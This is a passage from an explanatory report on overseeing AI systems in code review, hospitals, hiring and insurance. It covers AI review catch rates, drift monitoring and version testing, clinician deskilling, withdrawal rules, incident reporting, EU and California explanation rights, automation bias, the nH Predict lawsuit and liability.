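| Approximate number adopted | 14,500 | 14,600 |
| Approximate number not adopted | 11,200 | 73,400 |

Developers adopted almost equal numbers of suggestions from AI and human reviewers, but a much smaller share of the AI suggestions. For each AI suggestion they used, developers had to deal with about five they didn't, compared with fewer than one for human reviewers. In a sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions that someone had replied to, 28.7 percent were wrong. In another 24 percent, the AI had found a real problem but the developer fixed it differently. Adopted AI suggestions also made the code more complex than adopted human ones did.

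More than 95 percent of the AI reviewers' comments were about defects in the code or ways to improve it, but when people reviewed code written by other people, 31 percent of their comments asked what a change was for or why the author had made it. Such questions could reveal that the team had asked for the wrong thing, which is the error a specification and its tests are most likely to share.

None of this shows how many faults either kind of reviewer missed. Sellers of review tools may advertise how often developers accept the tools' comments, but that figure doesn't show missed faults either. A buyer should also ask what share of known faults the tool finds, who chose those faults, and how many false alarms it raises. Buyers need this evidence even if a tool makes review faster. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examined 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects and found that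 the involvement of AI agents was associated with faster decisions but not with better reviews.

The comparison by Zhong and colleagues also provides little evidence about AI reviewing AI. Only 928 of the conversations began with an AI agent reviewing AI-written code, and in 94 percent of those the same agent had written the code. A model that misreads an ambiguous request when writing code may misread it in the same way when reviewing it.

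Suppose 100 changes each contain a fault, and each of two AI reviewers catches 70 of the faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second reviewer catches 70 percent of the 30 faults the first one missed, leaving nine. But if the two tend to miss the same faults, the second might miss 25 of those 30. Each reviewer has the same catch rate in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

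The Bun port offers some evidence for each side. The reviewing sessions caught many faults in code written by the same model, so a separate session with different instructions clearly helps. But two such reviewers checked every line and still missed the 19 regressions. The disappearing error check looks like a shared mistake, since the two lines look equivalent unless the reader remembers one difference between the languages. A human reviewer might have missed it too. Using a model from another developer should make shared errors less likely but will not eliminate them, because different models learn from much of the same material. Zhong and colleagues had only 56 conversations in which one agent reviewed another's code, too few to measure the benefit.

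AI review is therefore most useful as an extra check before a person looks at the change. It can reasonably replace the human reviewer when a fault would do little harm and be easy to reverse, provided that someone still reads a random sample of the changes. The evidence does not yet support removing the human reviewer for code that handles payments, permissions or stored data.

A team can use a seeded-error test to measure how much an AI reviewer adds. The team gives its staff and the AI the same code with planted faults, then counts the faults that both miss. If the staff miss 10 of 40 faults and the AI misses eight of those 10, adding the AI only reduces the number that get through from 10 to eight, no matter how high its overall catch rate is.

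## Watching a system after launch and deciding when to withdraw it

A test before launch covers one version of a system, one set of cases and one group of reviewers. Later, the supplier can change the model, the cases can change, and the reviewers can lose the skill or habit of checking the output. Any of these changes can lead to the same wrong decisions about patients or applicants, but each calls for a different response, so the deployer needs to know which one happened.

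| What changed | Signal to watch | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The cases | The inputs or the share of flagged cases shifts, while answers to a fixed test set stay the same | Look for faulty data, test on recent cases, then adjust the threshold or retrain the model |
| The model | Answers to the fixed test set change | Keep or restore the old version until someone has read the new errors |
| The reviewers | They catch fewer planted errors, or almost never overturn an output | Give them fewer cases, more feedback and regular work without AI |

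### When the cases change

A hospital can notice new kinds of cases before it knows any outcomes if it records patients' ages, the share of missing readings and the share of patients who trigger an alert every week. If the share who trigger an alert jumps from its usual 15 percent to 24 percent (invented numbers), the patients may be sicker, or the laboratory may have started reporting lactate in different units. Staff should rule out faulty data first, since they can check that in an afternoon.

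A shift in the inputs does not prove that accuracy has fallen, and accuracy can fall without any visible shift, such as when a new treatment changes which patients get worse. A hospital therefore needs to test the system regularly on recent cases with confirmed outcomes, in addition to monitoring its inputs. A law firm that tested a drafting tool on contract disputes and now uses it for immigration appeals needs to do the same with recent appeals.

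### Rerunning the same cases after a version change

To detect changes in the model, the deployer keeps a fixed set of past cases with known answers. It stores the system's answer to each case, along with the model version, instructions and settings. When the supplier announces a new version, the deployer runs the same cases under the same conditions and compares each new answer with the stored one.

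Suppose accuracy on 500 cases falls from 92 to 89 percent.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 435 | 25 | 460 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 445 | 55 | 500 |

Both versions answered the same 500 cases, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the change in accuracy. On 465 cases, both versions were right or both were wrong, so those cases don't show which version is better. On the other 35, the old version was right 25 times and the new version 10 times. Someone who saw only the two percentages would have to treat them as results from two separate samples of 500, the second of which might have contained harder cases. A standard test that allows for this gives a p-value of about 0.11, which is weak evidence of a change.

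McNemar's test, also used in the changed-fact experiments, estimates how often chance would produce a split this uneven if neither version were better. Its statistic is (25 − 10)² ÷ (25 + 10), or 6.4, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. An exact calculation gives 0.017. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in accuracy runs from about 0.7 to 5.3 points. If each version had been tested on a separate sample, the interval would run from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 6.6.

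The deployer must keep the individual answers, because the totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction. If 55 right answers had become wrong and 40 wrong answers had become right, accuracy would have fallen by the same 3 points, but the p-value would be about 0.12. An LLM should also answer the set twice before the update, as in the changed-fact test, to show how many answers change by chance.

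Someone should then read the 25 new errors. A hospital might accept 25 clumsy summaries but reject an update that makes the system miss two drug allergies. Deployers can do this in time only if the contract requires the supplier to announce updates and keep both versions available for a period. Rerunning 50 of the cases every week would help detect unannounced changes. The deployer should keep the test cases private so that the supplier cannot tune the model to them, and should add a separate set of recent cases every year.

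### Outcomes that never appear

Testing on recent cases requires knowing the correct answers, and some decisions prevent anyone from learning them. Suppose an employer hires 40 of 1,000 applicants and 34 do well. It knows that 85 percent of its hires succeeded, but not how the 960 people it rejected would have done. If its ranking software starts to reject capable people with unusual careers, the success rate among hires may stay at 85 percent.

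Random samples of rejected applicants and unflagged patients can fill part of this gap. In an invented example, a system selects 1,000 of 10,000 patients for a heart scan, and the scans find disease in 300. The hospital also scans a random 300 of the other 9,000 and finds disease in three, or 1 percent. That suggests the system missed about 90 patients with disease and caught 300 of about 390, or 77 percent.

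Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. The system could have missed from about 19 to 260 cases, so it may have caught between 54 and 94 percent. Repeating the sample every few months narrows the range. Scanning only the patients whose doctors were worried would find more disease per scan, but it would leave out patients whom both the doctor and the system had overlooked.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

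The best-known evidence that AI can weaken its users' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The software was on some days and off others. The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

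The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients examined without AI were slightly younger and more often men. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the team had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

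In the same study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found before they started using it. This suggests that something besides their skill changed. Either the software did not make up for the doctors' loss of skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists the further objection that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced lesions did not fall significantly. The first part is weak. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same relative drop as the main result, but the estimate was less precise. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about 0.06 per examination, although there were too few to rule out a substantial fall. In a reply printed with a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Budzyń and colleagues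 call their work "hypothesis-generating", which is a fair description.

### Whether the skill returns

A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent with AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent, and after adjustment there was no sign of a lasting gain or loss.

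Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The trial cannot confirm this because nobody measured the Norwegian doctors' unaided performance during the AI period. They may have had no loss to recover from, particularly the experienced doctors, whom the AI did not help. For the experienced doctors, the results are also compatible with a lasting fall of about five points. No study here has shown a skill falling with AI use and then returning.

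Research that doesn't involve AI gives a rough idea of how quickly unused skills fade. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills that involve movement, found that people who stopped practising lost half of their initial gain in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. Doctors who examine patients with AI still practise some of the skill, so theirs may fade more slowly.

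### Programmers who learn with AI

People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill to check the AI's work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library (a package of ready-made code) with or without a GPT-4o assistant. Both groups could search the web and had 35 minutes to complete two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

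The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01), which is about 15 percent of the available points, although the paper reports 17 percent. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill reviewers need most, finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own. The AI group was not significantly faster.

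Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent and took only about two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may have preferred to ask about concepts. The experiment also lasted about an hour and measured the learning of a new skill, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

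*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a similar effect on simpler work, in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes of arithmetic or reading comprehension with AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked AI in early medical training to better colonoscopies later, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

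### Practice without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and auditing performance with and without AI separately. This is sensible, but no trial covered here has tested whether it preserves skill. Doctors in the Polish study worked without AI in almost half of the later examinations, so if their skill really declined, that much ordinary practice did not prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both colonoscopy studies, says in Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

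Practice may work better with feedback, as when a doctor examines recorded procedures and then sees what she missed. If practice fails to preserve skill, the separate audit will reveal the loss. A hospital should begin that audit before launch, since the Polish and Norwegian studies both needed an earlier figure for comparison. Repeating the seeded-error test every six months serves the same purpose for reviewers of text or code.

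### A withdrawal rule fixed in advance

A deployer should decide before launch what would justify switching the system off, because once staff depend on it, they can find an excuse for every bad month. The plan needs a threshold for switching it off, a person with the authority to do so, and a fallback that staff can still run.

The threshold for withdrawing a system should depend on how well its fallback works. Suppose a sepsis system catches 80 percent of cases at launch, and nurses with a paper points score catch 65 percent. Switching the system off when its catch rate falls to 75 percent would leave patients worse off, unless its false alarms had become harmful. The hospital might set the threshold at 70 percent and audit 50 confirmed cases a month.

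Small audits produce false alarms. A system that still catches 80 percent of cases has about a 3 percent chance of scoring below 70 percent in any one month's audit, and about a 31 percent chance of doing so at least once in a year. Requiring two bad months in a row cuts the yearly chance to about 1 percent, but it also means the hospital would keep using a system that has really fallen to 60 percent for at least another month. A compromise is to run a larger audit within days of the first bad month and switch the system off if that audit confirms the result. If a single failure puts patients in immediate danger, the hospital should switch the system off at once.

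A named doctor on duty should be able to pause the alerts at any hour without anyone else's approval. A committee can decide later whether to restart them, and it should include people whose budgets and reputations do not depend on the system. Meanwhile the software can keep running without showing alerts to staff, so the hospital can test a repair.

The fallback also has to be usable in practice. If paper scoring takes six nurse-hours a day and the ward can spare only two, the hospital has no fallback. Nurses hired since the launch may never have used the paper score. Using it for one shift twice a year would reveal both problems and prepare staff for a software outage. Similarly, an employer that withdrew a ranking its recruiters relied on would need to find time to read every application.

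### A sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI withdrew a sepsis alert that used Epic's original model. Covid-19 had changed the hospital's patients, and a fever was now less likely to indicate bacterial sepsis. The model was raising spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues describe the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

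The hospital could make this decision without understanding the model's calculations, but it needed staff who noticed the false alerts and a committee with the power to act on them. The cause was unusually obvious because everyone knew a pandemic had begun. A gradual change in referrals would be much easier to miss. Michigan later became one of the four health systems that used Epic's second version, so a withdrawal need not be permanent.

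### Which incidents must be reported

Legal duties to report depend on the kind of product and harm. The main rules for these four sectors cover medical devices, high-risk AI systems in the EU and breaches of personal data.

| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | A death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to | The FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
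| US hospital | A serious injury of the same kind | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Device manufacturer in the US | Such a death or injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | The FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| Developer of a high-risk AI system in the EU | A serious incident | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 after a death |
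| Organisation responsible for personal data in the EU | A breach likely to put people at risk | The data protection authority | 72 hours |

The fourth row comes from the EU's AI Act, whose main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Under the Act, a deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the developer and the authorities. Serious incidents include violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify even if nobody is injured. For AI in medical devices, the existing device rules still mostly cover physical harm.

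US reporting rules leave large gaps. Decision-support software that is exempt from regulation as a medical device is also exempt from device reporting, even if a patient dies after a doctor follows its advice. No general federal rule requires an employer to tell a regulator when its screening tool turns out to be biased. A lawyer must correct a false statement to a court, and the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 says she must also tell a current client about a material error. Neither duty requires her to tell the company that made the drafting tool.

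Hospitals can report device malfunctions to the FDA voluntarily, and any deployer can report a fault to its vendor. A contract can also require the vendor to tell a hospital within days when another customer has switched off the same version.

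## Reasons, records and responsibility owed to the people affected

Suppose a nurse applies for an intensive-care job at a hospital. Software scores her application 62 out of 100 and labels it a "low match". A recruiter sees the label and rejects her, and she writes to ask why. She might want to know what caused the score, what justified the rejection, or what would have changed the result. The hospital can answer some of these questions much more truthfully than others.

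### Three answers to "why?"

The hospital can list the information that went into the applicant's score of 62 and describe the general method, but it usually cannot trace the calculation to tell her what caused the score. If an LLM wrote a paragraph about her application, sending it to her as "the reason" could mislead her, because the paragraph may leave out what mattered. An honest reply would say that the hospital doesn't know exactly how the software reached the score.

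The hospital can justify rejecting the applicant if something other than the software's score supports the decision. If the job requires an intensive-care certificate and she has none, that is a sound reason to reject her, regardless of how the software worked. But the hospital should not claim that the recruiter relied on the missing certificate if someone noticed it only after she complained. If only the score supports the decision, the hospital can offer only the score's record of accuracy, and employers rarely have that record for the people they reject.

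The hospital can find out what would have changed the score by running the same version of the software on an altered application. Suppose this shows that the software misread her eight years of experience as three, and that correcting the mistake raises her score to 78. She now knows about a mistake that could hurt her elsewhere. But the test covers only the changes someone tried, and a ranking also depends on who else applied. The test also doesn't show what the recruiter would have decided, who might have rejected her even with a 78 because of the missing certificate.

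### The record to keep

None of these answers is possible months later unless the hospital kept the right records. The table continues the example.

| What to keep | Entry for this applicant | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, as the software read them | Résumé, plus the extracted "3 years' experience" | Finding the misreading |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Version 4.2, February instructions, "low match" below 70 | Running the case again |
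| The output shown to the recruiter | "62, low match", with two skills highlighted | Knowing what influenced her |
| What the recruiter changed, and why | No change, no reason given | Checking whether she made her own judgement |
| Times | Opened at 14:02:10, rejected at 14:02:19 | Seeing how long the review took |

The résumé was correct, so saving it alone would not have revealed the mistake, and the final decision alone would not have shown how little the recruiter did in nine seconds.

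Many organisations ask for a reason only when someone overrules the system. That makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing and may discourage overrides. A better rule is to ask for a short reason whether the person agrees or disagrees, either for every decision or for a random sample. A recruiter, for example, should write the reason in her own words when she makes the decision, because a menu of ready-made reasons would let her pick one without thinking.

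Such records hold sensitive information, so the deployer should limit who can open them and set a deletion date that falls after the deadline for a complaint or lawsuit.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. A recruiter's approval might not be enough to take an employer's decision outside this rule. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

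SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

Article 22 applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and the Court found its effects significant enough because, according to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court therefore treated producing the score as the decision, even though a bank acted on it.

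The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the woman could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given one because it generally did not know how the score worked.

A score that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

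The same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor whose customers reject almost everyone with a low score. The Court set no percentage, and the result would depend on the facts, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out about SCHUFA. Agreement with the scores is, on its own, weak evidence that recruiters rely on them. Suppose recruiters reject 990 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants. If similar recruiters who cannot see the scores would reject 800 of them, the scores account for about 190 rejections. If those recruiters would also reject 990, the scores may have made little difference. The argument about a gap is weaker when a hospital runs its own model, because the patient can ask the hospital directly.

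### The explanation that European law requires

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what a company must explain once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

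The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. A company cannot avoid this duty by saying its system is too complicated.

The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is the third answer from the nurse's example, and a deployer can often give it without understanding the model's internal calculations. But changing a few inputs may not reveal the principles a large model actually applied. A company that cannot describe those principles truthfully has good reason not to let such a model make these decisions alone.

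People have a separate right to see their personal data, including the profile a company has produced about them. The nurse could use this right to discover the "3 years' experience". A company cannot refuse all explanation to protect a trade secret. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that a court or regulator can weigh the secret against the person's rights in closed proceedings.

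### What the AI Act asks of developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act gives duties to both deployers and developers, which it calls providers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and overrule its output, and stop it. The developer's instructions must state the system's tested accuracy, but they need to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so the Act does not ban opaque systems.

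Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. The deployer must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. These logs record the system's operation and need not include the recruiter's reasons, so a deployer that wants a full record has to keep the rest itself.

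Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, this right applies even if a person made the final decision. The deployer of an opaque system can meet this duty more easily than the GDPR's. In hiring, for example, it can describe what the recruiter saw and the grounds for rejecting the applicant. But Article 86 covers only systems on a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment. A sepsis model that is high-risk because it is a medical device falls under a different part of the Act, so patients affected by it generally do not have this right.

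A hiring tool can still be classed as high-risk when a human makes the final decision. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance takes into account how much the tool actually influences the decision.

### The postponement to December 2027

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, health insurance and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other regulated products. Lawmakers fixed both dates, so late standards will not automatically delay the rules again.

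A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the new rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 well into 2028 without the new duties, as long as the vendor made no such change. The GDPR would still apply.

It is less clear whether people can already use Article 86. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so an applicant could argue that the right exists now. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed part, so an employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. An employer can avoid this dispute by answering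 the request anyway.

The Omnibus made two other changes that affect oversight. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. In exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, they may also use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. This would let an employer calculate selection rates that require such data.

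### California's rules

California has several narrower laws instead of a single AI Act like the EU's. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs. Since January 2025, state-regulated health plans have had to leave decisions about medical necessity to a licensed physician or another qualified professional. AI may assist, but it may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds.

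From 1 January 2027, the state's privacy rules also require larger businesses to give people information about the logic and outcome of certain automated decisions, including hiring decisions. A business falls outside these rules if someone who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

The two approaches could classify the same employer differently. The test in the SCHUFA judgment was how strongly the final decision depended on the score, while California's test is based on what the reviewer knows, does and may change. A trained recruiter with full authority who follows nearly every score might satisfy California's definition but leave the vendor at legal risk under the GDPR. California's test is easier to apply to a single decision, but the European test is better at detecting a review that makes no difference.

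### The case against requiring human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they expected people to catch algorithms' mistakes, although research showed that people generally did this badly. He argued that these policies can do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use. They also let the officials who bought the system and the company that built it blame whoever was supposed to catch the error.

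Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person may absorb the blame despite having had little control, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples included the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots misunderstood the situation they suddenly had to handle.

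Experiments with doctors give this criticism some support. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites one in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The AI may also have prevented errors, so they did not necessarily make more overall. But the finding shows why naming and training a reviewer, which a regulator can easily verify, is poor evidence that she will overrule bad advice.

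The criticism applies to some tasks more than others. It is usually fair for a court to sanction a lawyer who files an invented case, because she could have looked it up. Blaming a nurse for trusting a risk score makes sense only if something she could see, such as the patient's condition, should have made her doubt it.

### How a deployer could show that oversight works

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They reply that organisations should design oversight properly and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A reviewer needs to understand when to act and be able to do so, and her employer has to give her time and resources. They also recommend several layers of oversight. A radiologist can correct one report, but only someone who sees results from many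 patients can notice that the system is getting worse.

This reply is convincing only if a deployer tests those conditions. It can test whether reviewers have enough time and evidence by randomly assigning cases to different kinds of review. In an invented example, the system makes 50 serious errors per 1,000 cases, of which 45 remain after a five-minute review and 20 remain after a twenty-minute review with the full file. Someone signs off after the short review, but it catches few of the errors. The deployer would need about 600 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop from 50 to 20. It would need more than 28,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the drop from 50 to 45, so a small test could easily miss a benefit that size.

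The deployer can test whether reviewers have real authority by counting how often managers reverse their overrides and checking whether reviewers who disagree with the system more often are also more likely to miss their targets or get worse appraisals. A reviewer who may overrule the system in theory but loses a bonus for doing so has little real authority. The number of overrides alone is weak evidence, because an accurate system should need few.

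Green's proposal is compatible with this reply. He wants institutions to show that oversight works before they rely on it, and not to use the algorithm if they cannot. The remaining disagreement is about how often deployers will be able to show this. The evidence on over-reliance suggests that many could not with their current workloads.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The outcome of a lawsuit over denied care depends on whether doctors really made the decisions an insurer attributes to them. The lawsuit involves nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, whose insurance business runs Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people.

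In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family then paid for his care for about a year. The families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and pressed employees to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of its predictions.

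The complaint also claims that the tool has an error rate of over 90 percent, because patients won more than nine in ten appeals. It says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals. Those 18 people were wrongly denied care, but their appeals are very weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials, since patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal. The low appeal rate isn't evidence that the other denials were right either, because a sick 91-year-old may be unable to appeal.

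UnitedHealth says that doctors, not nH Predict, decide on coverage, using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. It says the tool helps staff, families and care providers plan for a patient's needs. It also argued that the patients should have completed Medicare's appeals process first and that federal law displaced their state-law claims.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from completing the appeals but dismissed most of their claims, leaving those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's own plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether the company had kept that promise without the court interfering with Medicare's rules. The judge did not decide whether the tool was inaccurate or had replaced the doctors. The ruling moved the case towards the exchange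 of evidence, and the court's docket would show any later rulings or settlement.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, the justification for a denial and its cause. A doctor may be able to justify a denial from the patient's chart even if the AI's prediction caused it. To find out whether it did, the court would need to know when the doctor saw the prediction, what else she read, how long she spent and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with it. If the insurer recorded this information, the record could support either side.

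### Who may have to pay

When a patient is harmed, more than one party may be liable. In the earlier example, a doctor follows a sepsis alert and misses internal bleeding. A court in the United States would normally ask whether she acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. Following the alert would not excuse her if the patient's recent surgery and other signs should have led her to look for bleeding. A doctor who overruled an alert would not be negligent merely because the alert turned out to be right.

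The hospital may be liable for its own negligence as well as its employee's. A patient could argue that the hospital skipped local validation, ignored complaints about false alerts, or gave the doctor four minutes for a review that takes fifteen. A claim of this kind is the best legal answer to Elish's concern because it addresses the decisions of the people who set the conditions the doctor worked under. But it requires evidence that an injured patient rarely has at the start.

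The developer may be liable for a defective product or for failing to warn of a known weakness. US courts have disagreed on whether software counts as a product. A developer may also argue that the doctor was responsible for judging the advice, and contracts often limit what a hospital can recover from a vendor. Exemption from FDA device regulation does not by itself protect the developer from a lawsuit. In hiring, *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a vendor can share liability with the employers that use its software.

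The patient also has to show that the fault caused the harm. If the doctor would have missed the bleeding even without the alert, the claim against the developer is weak, though the claim against the doctor may still succeed. A note she made before seeing the alert would help a court decide whether she would have missed the bleeding anyway.

Europe is making this easier for some victims. Bauer notes that EU countries must put a new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, although the Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in February 2025. The new directive requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to disprove the presumption. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological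 harm, and damage to property or data. It does not cover the loss of a job opportunity, so the rejected nurse would have to rely on privacy, employment or discrimination law.
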